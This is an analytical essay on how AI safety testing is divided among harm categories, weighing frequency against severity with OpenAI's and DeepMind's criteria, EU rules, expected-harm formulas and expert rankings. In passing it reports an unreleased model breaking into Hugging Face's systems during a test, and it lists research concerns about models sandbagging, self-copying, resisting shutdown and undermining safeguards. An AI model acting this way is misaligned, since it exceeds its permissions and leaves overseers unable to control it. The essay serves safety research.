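# Weighing How Often Against How Bad: Dividing AI Safety Testing Among Kinds of Harm

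## Which harms safety tests concentrate on, and the reasons developers give

AI safety testing checks, before and after release, whether an AI model can cause harm or help someone else cause it. The harms range from giving a distressed teenager bad advice to helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers have limited staff time, money, computing and expert attention for this work, so they have to divide it among harm categories such as self-harm, fraud and biological weapons. Some of the largest developers reserve their deepest tests for catastrophic harms, in which a single event kills many people or does billions of dollars in damage. Everyday harms can also be fatal, but they occur in frequent, separate cases that each affect one person or a few. They mostly get broader and shallower tests.

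A developer with one more month for safety testing might have to decide which of two kinds of conversation should get it. In the first, a fifteen-year-old spends an hour telling ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about suicidal thoughts. Researchers at Common Sense Media, a non-profit, staged conversations like this in 2026, using new teen accounts linked to a parent's account. According to TechRadar's *'Unacceptable risk': ChatGPT's new teen safety features fail to protect children*, none of them set off the alert that ChatGPT is supposed to send to parents, though older accounts with weeks of similar conversations eventually did. In the second, a person with basic training in biology asks a model for step-by-step help in making a known pathogen. Such requests are presumably far rarer, and most people who make them would fail anyway, but one who succeeded might kill thousands.

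### Routine tests and capability evaluations

A developer would test for the two conversations quite differently. For the first, it would use a routine test of refusals and responses. Testers write many prompts across many harm categories, send them to the model as the public uses it, and grade whether each reply refuses, supplies dangerous detail, or points the person to help. The result is a failure rate for each category. Common Sense Media's study has this form, although an outside body ran it. It used more than 4,000 prompts, sent from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, with child psychiatrists and a paediatrician advising. TechRadar reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay but failed to direct the user to appropriate help in more than 25% of the situations that the experts had designed to require it. A developer can act on a number like that and run the same prompts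 again next month. The number does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use, since it covers only situations designed for the test.

The pathogen request calls for a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do at its strongest, usually before release and with its refusals removed. Testers remove the refusals because a determined attacker may find a way round them, and the developer needs to know what the model could then do for that attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, describes the steps. Staff first run automated tests on proxies, tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, and compare the results with performance levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI then gathers evidence that takes more work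 to obtain. Experts try to draw the harmful behaviour out of the model, and the company consults specialists and uses outside evaluations, which it calls "resource-intensive". OpenAI then judges all the evidence together. It treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may get more out of the same model later, and it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out.

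OpenAI automates part of its testing for speed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announces the company's current testing policy, explains that OpenAI now improves models so often that its tests have to keep pace, and that expert-led "deep dives" check whether the automated tests measure the right things. Adding prompts for another everyday category takes fairly little work, but a new catastrophic category needs specialists, a theory of how the harm would come about, and validated proxies. This partly explains why developers keep the list of catastrophic categories short.

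Only a handful of companies test hardest for catastrophic harms, though the published policies of the leading companies might suggest that the practice is more common. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms examined reported substantive testing for capabilities with large-scale risks such as bio- or cyber-terrorism, and adds that even those evaluations appeared to lack validity.

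### OpenAI's five criteria

The most explicit published rule for choosing categories stands in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version carries the date 15 April 2025. OpenAI gives a capability the status of a "Tracked Category", and measures it at every release that the policy covers, if the capability creates a risk that meets all of five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, would enable a severe harm.
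2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow capability evaluations whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model (a worked-out account of who would do what, and by which steps) ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator by using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
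5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome has occurred, people feel the severe harm at once, or it will follow inevitably because no feasible remedy exists.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself. Self-improvement does not directly harm anyone, but OpenAI includes it because a sudden acceleration could bring new capabilities and risks faster than its oversight could catch them.

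OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention. OpenAI may not release a High model until it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards.

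The teenager's conversation does well on some of these criteria. A causal path from a bad reply to a death is easy to describe, and the 4,000 graded prompts provide a rough measurement. It is arguable whether the harm is net new, because teenagers could find dangerous material online long before 2021, though probably nothing that would discuss it with them for an hour. One death is far short of thousands, so the case fails on severity unless someone counts separate cases together.

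Severity alone is not enough, however. Nuclear and radiological weapons could kill thousands, yet OpenAI puts them in a second tier, the "Research Categories", for areas that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria. In its later governance document, OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. The other Research Categories all concern the behaviour of models themselves: acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, copying themselves and resisting shutdown, and undermining the safeguards people place on them. The criteria thus limit the first tier to very severe harms that a laboratory can also test for in advance.

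OpenAI also considers how often harms happen. The dangers it lists at the High level in cybersecurity include a larger volume of existing kinds of attack, and in biology it worries about the "likelihood and frequency" of terror events with known agents. A common crime could in principle satisfy the net-new criterion if AI made it easy enough to commit on a new scale, but it would still have to meet the severity threshold.

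### Why the bar is so high

OpenAI defends the bar in a footnote, saying that it is set high to ensure that the gravest risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This brief argument has two possible readings. It may be about organisation. Users, parents and journalists complain to a company about everyday harms every day, but nobody complains about a pandemic that has not happened, so a separate list with its own committee and release conditions keeps the rare risk from being crowded out. That reading seems sound as far as it goes. The footnote may instead mean that magnitude should decide how much effort a harm receives. That argument omits frequency, which expected harm depends on as well as severity.

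The same principle applies within a single category. OpenAI builds safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as the indicator for both because biological threats could be more severe.

Google DeepMind has offered a fuller reason. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues describe the usual way of handling a technology's risks, which they call "observe and mitigate". Developers release the product, see what goes wrong, and then aim stricter measures at the problems that actually occur. Shah and colleagues accept this method for most harms. For severe harms, which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, they call for precaution instead, because waiting to observe the first case means suffering it. On this view, both of the opening conversations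 deserve attention, but at different times. The developer looks for the pathogen problem before release and can learn about the teenager's problem from use, which means that real teenagers have the conversations from which the developer learns.

OpenAI states that its safety work covers a broad spectrum of risks, many of them below the severity bar, and its announcements in the autumn of 2026 support this. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* describes restrictions on practical weapons information for teenagers and a feature that ends chats in which a user seems to fixate on violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November, describes a tool for detecting abuse material and support for investigators. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that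 the company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and further ones every six months. These measures are substantial, but most are product rules, detection and reporting. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a High result in biology triggers a release condition, but a poor result on self-harm does not.

### The European criteria and the competing thresholds

In the European Union, the law partly determines which harms developers test for. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a recognised way to comply. The European Commission (2025) describes the Code's safety and security chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices for managing risks from the most advanced models. Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the high-impact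 capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable damage to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An appendix to the chapter lists further features that count towards classifying a risk as systemic, including speed, difficulty of reversal, a tendency to cascade, and the potential for a few actors to do disproportionate damage.

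Some of this definition, especially irreversibility, resembles OpenAI's list. Reach and fundamental rights have no counterpart there, and they allow for a harm that affects many people slightly. In practice, the compulsory part of the chapter is narrower than the definition. CSET lists four risks that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, which is related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had moved out of its own framework three months earlier. Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the probability and severity of each risk they find. They set the acceptable level of risk themselves, but must do so in advance. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will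 often need state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk.

How bad an event must be before it counts varies a good deal between documents, even between two from the same company.

| Source | What counts as severe or catastrophic | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
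| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, April 2025 | Significant harm to humanity; no figure, but harms that happen regularly do not count | Not stated |

The lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, in its governance document, follows California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. In dollars, it is less than a hundredth of the company's own threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. An accident that killed 500 people would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. Even the lower threshold excludes self-harm and ordinary fraud. The governance document uses the four European categories and requires the losses to arise from a single incident, so separate small cases don't count, however many there are.

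Google DeepMind excludes frequent harms more directly, by definition. Shah and colleagues write that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". Frequency would raise a harm's place in a ranking by total damage, but here it removes the harm from the severe class. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold for severe harm open because they think society should set it. Six outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) found this unsatisfactory. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they argue that without a consensus in society, the company has to say what scale of harm it means. They also object that it gives no reason for leaving less severe harms out of the case. To do their review, they had to adopt their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000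 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

OpenAI's criteria may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says more mildly that OpenAI was "looking to evolve" it. Two events prompted the decision. Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring is now compulsory for training runs of OpenAI's most capable models and adds roughly 20% to their computing cost.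 Both events involve catastrophic risks, and neither gives OpenAI an obvious reason to lower the severity bar. On 1 September the company was still applying the existing thresholds to Astra. The posts on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version, so the five criteria of April 2025 are the latest that OpenAI is known to have published.

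## Expected harm: multiplying how often by how bad

Expected harm combines the severity of a harm with its frequency, which OpenAI's footnote leaves out. For one kind of event, it is the frequency of the event multiplied by the average severity of one occurrence. For a whole harm category, it is the sum over all the kinds of event in that category:

expected harm per year = sum over events of (occurrences per year × average severity of one occurrence)

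Suppose a chatbot contributes to 40 suicides a year. If severity is counted in deaths, the expected harm is 40 deaths a year. Suppose the same model also creates a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills two million people. Multiplying that chance by two million deaths also gives an expected harm of 40 deaths a year. These figures are invented, but they show the appeal of the formula. It puts a teenager's conversation about suicide and a request for help with a pathogen on one scale, so neither gets priority merely because it is common or terrible.

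Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm, but it does not prescribe multiplying them. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks of every kind, seems more specific. As *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, organisations should rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm. However, the best division of a budget also depends on what each extra unit of effort achieves.

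### From a request to a harm

Developers rarely observe the frequency of a harm. They see messages, and several things have to happen between a message and an injury. Someone makes a request, the model gives an unsafe answer, someone acts on the answer, and the action does harm. The frequency is therefore itself a product:

harms per year = requests per year × share answered unsafely × share of those answers that someone acts on × share of those actions that do harm

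The number of messages that filters or reviewers flag in a harm category measures only the requests. Suppose filters flag 10,000 messages about weapons in a month and 500 about self-harm. The model answers 1% of the weapons messages unsafely, people act on 1% of those answers, and 10% of those actions hurt someone, for an average of 0.1 harms a month. For self-harm, the corresponding shares are 10%, 20% and 10%, for an average of one harm a month. Self-harm then causes ten times as much harm as weapons, with a twentieth as many flagged messages. These percentages are made up, but a developer who knows only the two message counts can't rule them out.

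*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared human severity ratings of prompts and responses for sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of the pairs, equally harmful in 36%, and more harmful in 3%. Estimating harm from prompts alone would therefore overstate the harm in the responses most of the time. It would also miss some harm entirely, because in part of the 3% the prompt was innocent and the model added harmful detail that nobody had asked for.

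The usual safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, has the opposite gap. It measures the share of prompts that a model answers unsafely, but the test's designers chose the prompts, so the score contains no information about how often people make such requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% of them mainly report pass-or-fail rates. They then showed what happens when one adds the missing number. They took published refusal rates for twenty models, subtracted each from one to get a failure rate, and multiplied it by the share of real queries that fall into the category, using WildChat, a public collection of about a million real exchanges with a chatbot. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the calculation gives these results:

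| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Requests per million real queries | Estimated unsafe answers per million real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 59,300 | about 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 7,900 | about 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1,400 | about 70 |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 500 | about 11 |

Estimated exposure differs by a factor of roughly a thousand across the four categories, even though all four refusal rates are above 0.8, which might suggest that the model handles them about equally well. Most of the difference in exposure comes from what people ask for, and the rest from the model.

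Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample of users and that they aim to show the pattern rather than give precise estimates. The calculation also treats every answer other than a refusal as unsafe, and it applies a rate measured on test prompts to whatever people really type. Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model in the same family, refused every self-harm prompt in the test, so the calculation puts its exposure at zero, which is not credible for a model with many users. The models are also two years old. These problems are unlikely to close a thousandfold gap, but they could easily change any single figure several-fold.

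The table ranks self-harm last, but it leaves out severity, so it isn't enough to decide how little to test self-harm. Self-harm has a larger expected harm than sexual content if an unsafe answer about self-harm does, on average, more than about a thousand times as much damage as one involving sexual content. That is plausible if much of the sexual content is fiction that hurts nobody, but much less plausible if some of it depicts real people or children. Which expected harm is larger depends on the later steps, including who acts and who gets hurt, and there is little data on those.

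One way to fill the gap is to ask raters. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) attempts this for ordinary advice, using one seven-point scale for how severe a harm would be and another for how likely it is to happen to the particular user who gets the answer. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets the top rating for likelihood, although the same advice might not harm someone with a salary. The ratings therefore account for the user's situation, but a 7 for likelihood is a rater's judgement, not an observed rate.

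Yu and colleagues also estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries, or about 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of real queries contain a known jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. In a benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo complied with about 0.6% of jailbreak prompts that concerned copyright. They estimate that about two in a thousand alleged infringements reach a federal court. Multiplying these figures gives less than half a court case a year, and at a typical award of $31,591 the expected liability is in the region of $10,000 a year. They present this as an illustration of the method, with rough inputs that others should replace.

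The formula requires the average award, but $31,591 is the typical one, meaning the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale. The awards varied widely: $345 is two standard deviations below the midpoint, and $2.9 million is two above. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, a few huge awards raise the average to about $400,000, nearly thirteen times the typical award. The expected liability is then about $130,000. Yu and colleagues chose the typical award to show baseline exposure, but an expected loss has to include rare large cases, weighted by how often they occur. Under a power law, these cases can make up most of the total.

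The formula also assumes that average severity stays the same when frequency changes. Yu and colleagues doubt this for some harms. For example, they think twice as many failures on extremist prompts might do far more than twice the damage, since extremism spreads from person to person. In such a case, evaluators have to estimate average severity at the frequency they expect, because an estimate based on last year's smaller number of failures will be too low.

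### What a single product hides

Some risk analysts think multiplication discards too much information, even when the inputs are perfect. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call it misleading to say that risk is probability times consequence. Multiplication equates a rare, very damaging event with a common, mild one, and they regard these as "clearly not the same thing at all". In the invented example, the suicides and the pandemic both came to 40 deaths a year. That is a fair forecast of next year's deaths from the suicides, but no year would have 40 pandemic deaths, because almost every year would have none and the exception would have two million.

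Kaplan and Garrick propose to define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. An analyst writes one line for each scenario, consisting of a description, a likelihood and a measure of damage. In their notation the risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, … N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its damage. To draw the list, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the worst one backwards. The result is a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the chance of at least that much. In the example, the chance of at least one death in a year is close to certainty for the suicides and 1 in 50,000 for the pandemic. The chance of at least a million deaths is nil for the suicides and still 1 in 50,000 for the pandemic. Expected harm is the mean of such a curve,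 and Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the curve itself.

A developer with one month for testing still has to choose, and a pair of curves does not always rank two risks. If one curve lies above the other at every level of damage, no sensible way of weighing severity could reverse their order. Here the curves cross, so the order depends on whether a death that comes with two million others should count the same as a death that comes alone, or for more. Expected harm counts every death equally. That is a respectable moral position, and people who multiply frequency by severity have adopted it whether or not they noticed.

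The list also lets someone dividing up evaluation effort include several kinds of damage, such as deaths and financial losses, without setting an exchange rate between them. It can cover harms nobody has thought of, too. Kaplan and Garrick add a scenario called "other" to answer the possible objection that no list of reactor accidents is ever complete, then ask what probability the evidence supports for that scenario. AI benchmarks provide little evidence for estimating that probability. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known harms with triggers fixed in advance, and two look for wholly unforeseen ones.

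Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, expressed as a number. The rate of unsafe answers about self-harm is a frequency, which anyone with the logs could count. The annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is a probability, because there is no series of past cases to count. They find this acceptable, arguing that when data are lacking there is nothing else to use. But a table of expected harms lists both kinds of number in the same column, so a reader cannot tell which are based on counts.

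A few AI benchmarks have begun to report more than an average. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in model answers, treats worst-case failures as more important than average behaviour, so it summarises the spread of harm scores over a set of prompts with statistics that are sensitive to the most harmful answers. The scores come from three language models, which partly overlap with the models under test. These scores are ratings of text and don't directly measure damage in the world.

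A deeper objection is that this arithmetic does not suit AI at all. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI systems fail because of interactions among people, institutions and software, not because parts break at a steady rate, so probabilities may give false assurance. They answer that the same is true of nuclear plants and aircraft, whose engineers treat such estimates as incomplete but still use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. That seems a reasonable defence of rough estimates, but it does not justify choosing which harm to test based on a small difference between two estimates.

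### Risk matrices

Organisations that don't have numbers often instead use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high" in each cell. In a 2008 mathematical critique, the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

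The errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that graver harms are rarer. In the argument as the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains it, a random ranking then does better than the matrix. For example, suppose a matrix counts a harm as "frequent" if it has more than ten cases a year and "severe" if it kills more than ten people per case. It rates a harm "low" if it is neither, "medium" if it is one of them and "high" if it is both. A harm with eight cases a year and eight deaths per case kills 64 people a year and is rated "low". A harm that occurs once every two years and kills 40 people each time has an expected toll of 20 a year and is rated "medium". A harm with 40 cases a year and one death in every two cases also kills 20 people a year and is rated "medium". The matrix therefore ranks both harms that kill 20 people a year above the one that kills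 64.

Everyday and catastrophic harms fit this pattern, at least at the two ends. Nobody seems to have measured how strong the correlation is across a developer's full list of categories. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's worry in a public health case about tainted blood, still consider the matrix useful for prompting discussion and for separating high risks from low ones. The exact boundaries between ratings hardly matter for that purpose, but they do matter when a rating decides which tests a developer runs.

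OpenAI already uses something close to a matrix in its testing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on training models to give safe partial answers instead of flat refusals, uses a model to grade unsafe responses on four levels that combine the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. A response is "negligible" if the worst case is mild or if harm is extremely unlikely. It is "high" if the worst case is grave, or if a moderate or grave harm is likely. A response with a one-in-a-billion chance of contributing to a pandemic fits both definitions, because harm is extremely unlikely but the worst case is grave. A response likely to cause an everyday harm of moderate severity is also "high". This may matter little for the paper's purpose, which is to show that the new models fail less badly than the old ones, but the same grades would be a poor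 guide to which harm category deserves the next month of testing.

### Asking 272 experts

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks by both likelihood and severity is the MIT-led study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026. It uses the Delphi method, in which researchers question experts in several rounds, show them the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and let them revise. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misaligned AI. For each risk within their expertise, panel members divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

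MIT FutureTech, the group that hosts the results, sets out the levels for ten kinds of harm, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms. If a risk could cause several kinds, the experts were to use whichever gave the highest level. Two of the ten read as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
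| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within the five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. If they instead make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the panel's estimates were still above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. A developer could test a model for the first two. The other three depend largely on markets and politics, and Saeri and colleagues say technical safeguards on models cannot resolve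 the structural dynamics behind them.

"Catastrophe" here can mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or the collapse of democratic norms, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. It also doesn't have to be a single event. In a pilot, Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Those yearly totals combine losses from many separate cases, which OpenAI's governance document excludes. The change also left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now fits no level.

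Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and 10% as a reference level for comparison, not an objective threshold. The panelists specialize in AI risk and may be more worried than other experts. They also have no record as forecasters, which affects how far anyone should trust their probabilities. Adding the probabilities of separate risks does not give the probability of at least one catastrophe, because catastrophes may be correlated. The study also ranks risks only by danger and does not estimate how much work on each risk would reduce it, which matters just as much for dividing a testing budget.

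The experts' worries did not always match their severity ratings. When all of them picked the three risks that concerned them most, "overreliance and unsafe use" ranked eighth of 24, but twentieth by severity. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines this risk to include emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it, so the teenager's conversation would probably belong here. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect the topic's prominence outside the field, or concerns that the severity scale does not capture.

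### The trouble with averaging ranks

To order the 24 risks by severity, Saeri and colleagues number the severity levels 1 to 5 and take the average for each risk, weighted by the experts' points. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic has an "expected severity" of 2.55. We call this Risk A and compare it with an invented Risk B, which has no chance of catastrophe but is more likely to be substantial or severe. The deaths assigned to each level are also illustrative.

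| Level | Deaths, for illustration | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 2. Minor | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| 3. Substantial | 10 | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Severe | 10,000 | 15% | 40% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 1,000,000 | 5% | 0% |
| Average rank | | 2.55 | 3.30 |
| Expected deaths | | about 51,500 | about 4,000 |

Risk B is clearly worse by average rank, but Risk A has almost thirteen times as many expected deaths. The 5% chance of catastrophe accounts for 50,000 of Risk A's 51,500 expected deaths. A developer who followed the average ranks would put the extra month of testing into Risk B.

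The reversal depends on the numbers in the second column. The severe level runs up to a million deaths, so 10,000 is only one possible value for it. If severe outcomes killed more than about 200,000 people on average, B would have the higher expected toll. The level is too wide to determine from the experts' points alone whether it does.

Averaging the ranks is misleading because it treats the step from negligible to minor as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic. In money, minor losses begin at $10,000, substantial ones at $1 million, severe ones at $100 million and catastrophic ones at $100 billion, so each step multiplies the loss by a hundred or more. The rank is therefore roughly the logarithm of the loss, and an average of logarithms describes a typical outcome. This understates rare, very large losses, as the same shortcut did with the $31,591 copyright award.

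The study's results show the effect on a smaller scale. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads to unsafe releases) tie for first place, each with an average of 3.49. Their estimated chances of catastrophe are 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so the last figure may not be lower. If it is, the equal averages don't show a difference of almost five percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues publish these chances beside the averages, so a careful reader can see the difference.

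The scale also implies an exchange rate between deaths and money. Its catastrophic level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 a death. The threshold in OpenAI's governance document, 50 deaths or $1 billion, implies $20 million a death, two hundred times as much. Neither document presents these figures as the value of a life, and Saeri and colleagues concede that the anchors for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent. But the scale's low figure lets financial harms reach the top level far more easily than deadly ones do. This raises fraud's ranking relative to pandemics, though no one has argued that it should.

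Arithmetic on ranks is common in AI testing. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific questions, rates the hazard of each question from 1 to 5. If the model does not refuse, the benchmark multiplies that rank by a factor between a quarter and one, which reflects how usable the answer is and how much it adds to what people already know. A complete answer scores between 1, for the least hazardous questions, and 5, for the most hazardous. Five complete answers to the least hazardous questions therefore count as much as one to the most hazardous, which is hard to believe if the hazards range from a laboratory accident to a weapon. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and that 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

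*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), however, makes a case for ranks. It argues that numerical severities for AI harms are frequently arbitrary and that trained curators often rate the same incident differently, so it uses only the order of the severity levels. The paper reports that its ranking of harm categories, drawn from a public database of incidents, stays stable when noise is added to the annotations. Political and physical harms rank as the most urgent. Stability is useful, but a stable method can still omit what matters, and a database of past incidents contains no catastrophe that has yet to happen.

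The order of the severity levels is sometimes enough to show which of two risks is worse. If Risk B had at least as large a share as Risk A at or above every level, B would be worse however many deaths each level stood for. In the example, B has more at or above the minor, substantial and severe levels, but A has more at the catastrophic level. This is a five-level version of Kaplan and Garrick's crossing curves, and order alone can't settle it. Someone has to judge how much worse a catastrophe is than a severe harm. Averaging ranks counts it as one rank worse. Using rough numbers at least lets others see the judgment and change it.

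Even with better numbers, a ranking would not be enough to decide which tests to fund. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) examines the common practice of scoring risk-reducing activities and funding them from the top of the list down until the money runs out. Cox says the uncertain benefits of different activities are often correlated, and when they are, this practice can fail to choose the set of activities that reduces risk most. For instance, two sets of tests that rely on the same way of getting round a model's refusals might each rank high but be a poor pair to fund together.

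## Heavy tails: when a few events cause most of the harm

Expected harm depends on the average severity of an event, and for some kinds of harm a few events determine that average. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, list 72 epidemics since 429 BC. Half of them killed fewer than about 76,000 people each, but the Black Death killed nearly 140 million, almost two-fifths of all the deaths on the list. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, extreme events like this account for much of the total. If biological attacks and large cyberattacks have heavy tails while self-harm and ordinary fraud do not, a developer who divides testing by the number of incidents will neglect the kinds of events that cause most of the harm.

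### The power law

The standard model of a heavy tail is the power law. Let S be the severity of an event and s_min the lowest severity at which the law applies. The chance that an event is worse than some level s is then

P(S > s) = (s_min/s)^α

The exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare. An event ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, which means a thousand times at α = 3, a hundred times at α = 2, and only about five times at α = 0.7, so a low α means a heavy tail. Bell curves fall off much faster than power laws. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference with height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the real average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

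For α above 1, the largest fraction q of events causes this share of the total harm:

share = q^(1−1/α)

Events in the top fraction q by severity have a severity of at least s_min × q^(−1/α). The average severity above any threshold is α/(α−1) times that threshold, so these events are on average q^(−1/α) times as severe as events in general. Multiplying that ratio by q, their share of the events, gives their share of the harm, q^(1−1/α). The worst 1% of events cause about 5% of the harm at α = 3, 10% at α = 2 and 46% at α = 1.2.

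When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. We can see why by sorting events into bands of 1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. The events in each band are ten times as bad as those in the band below and 10^α times as rare. At α = 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the average as the one below it, so the sum approaches a finite limit. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and at α = 0.7, each adds twice as much as the one below it. In both of these cases, the sum grows without limit if there is no largest band.

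Even when the average is finite, a short record usually understates it. At α = 1.2, a record of 100 events has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%, and its expected average is then only a little over half the true one. A few records contain an enormous event and greatly overstate the average. These errors cancel out over many records, but a developer has only one.

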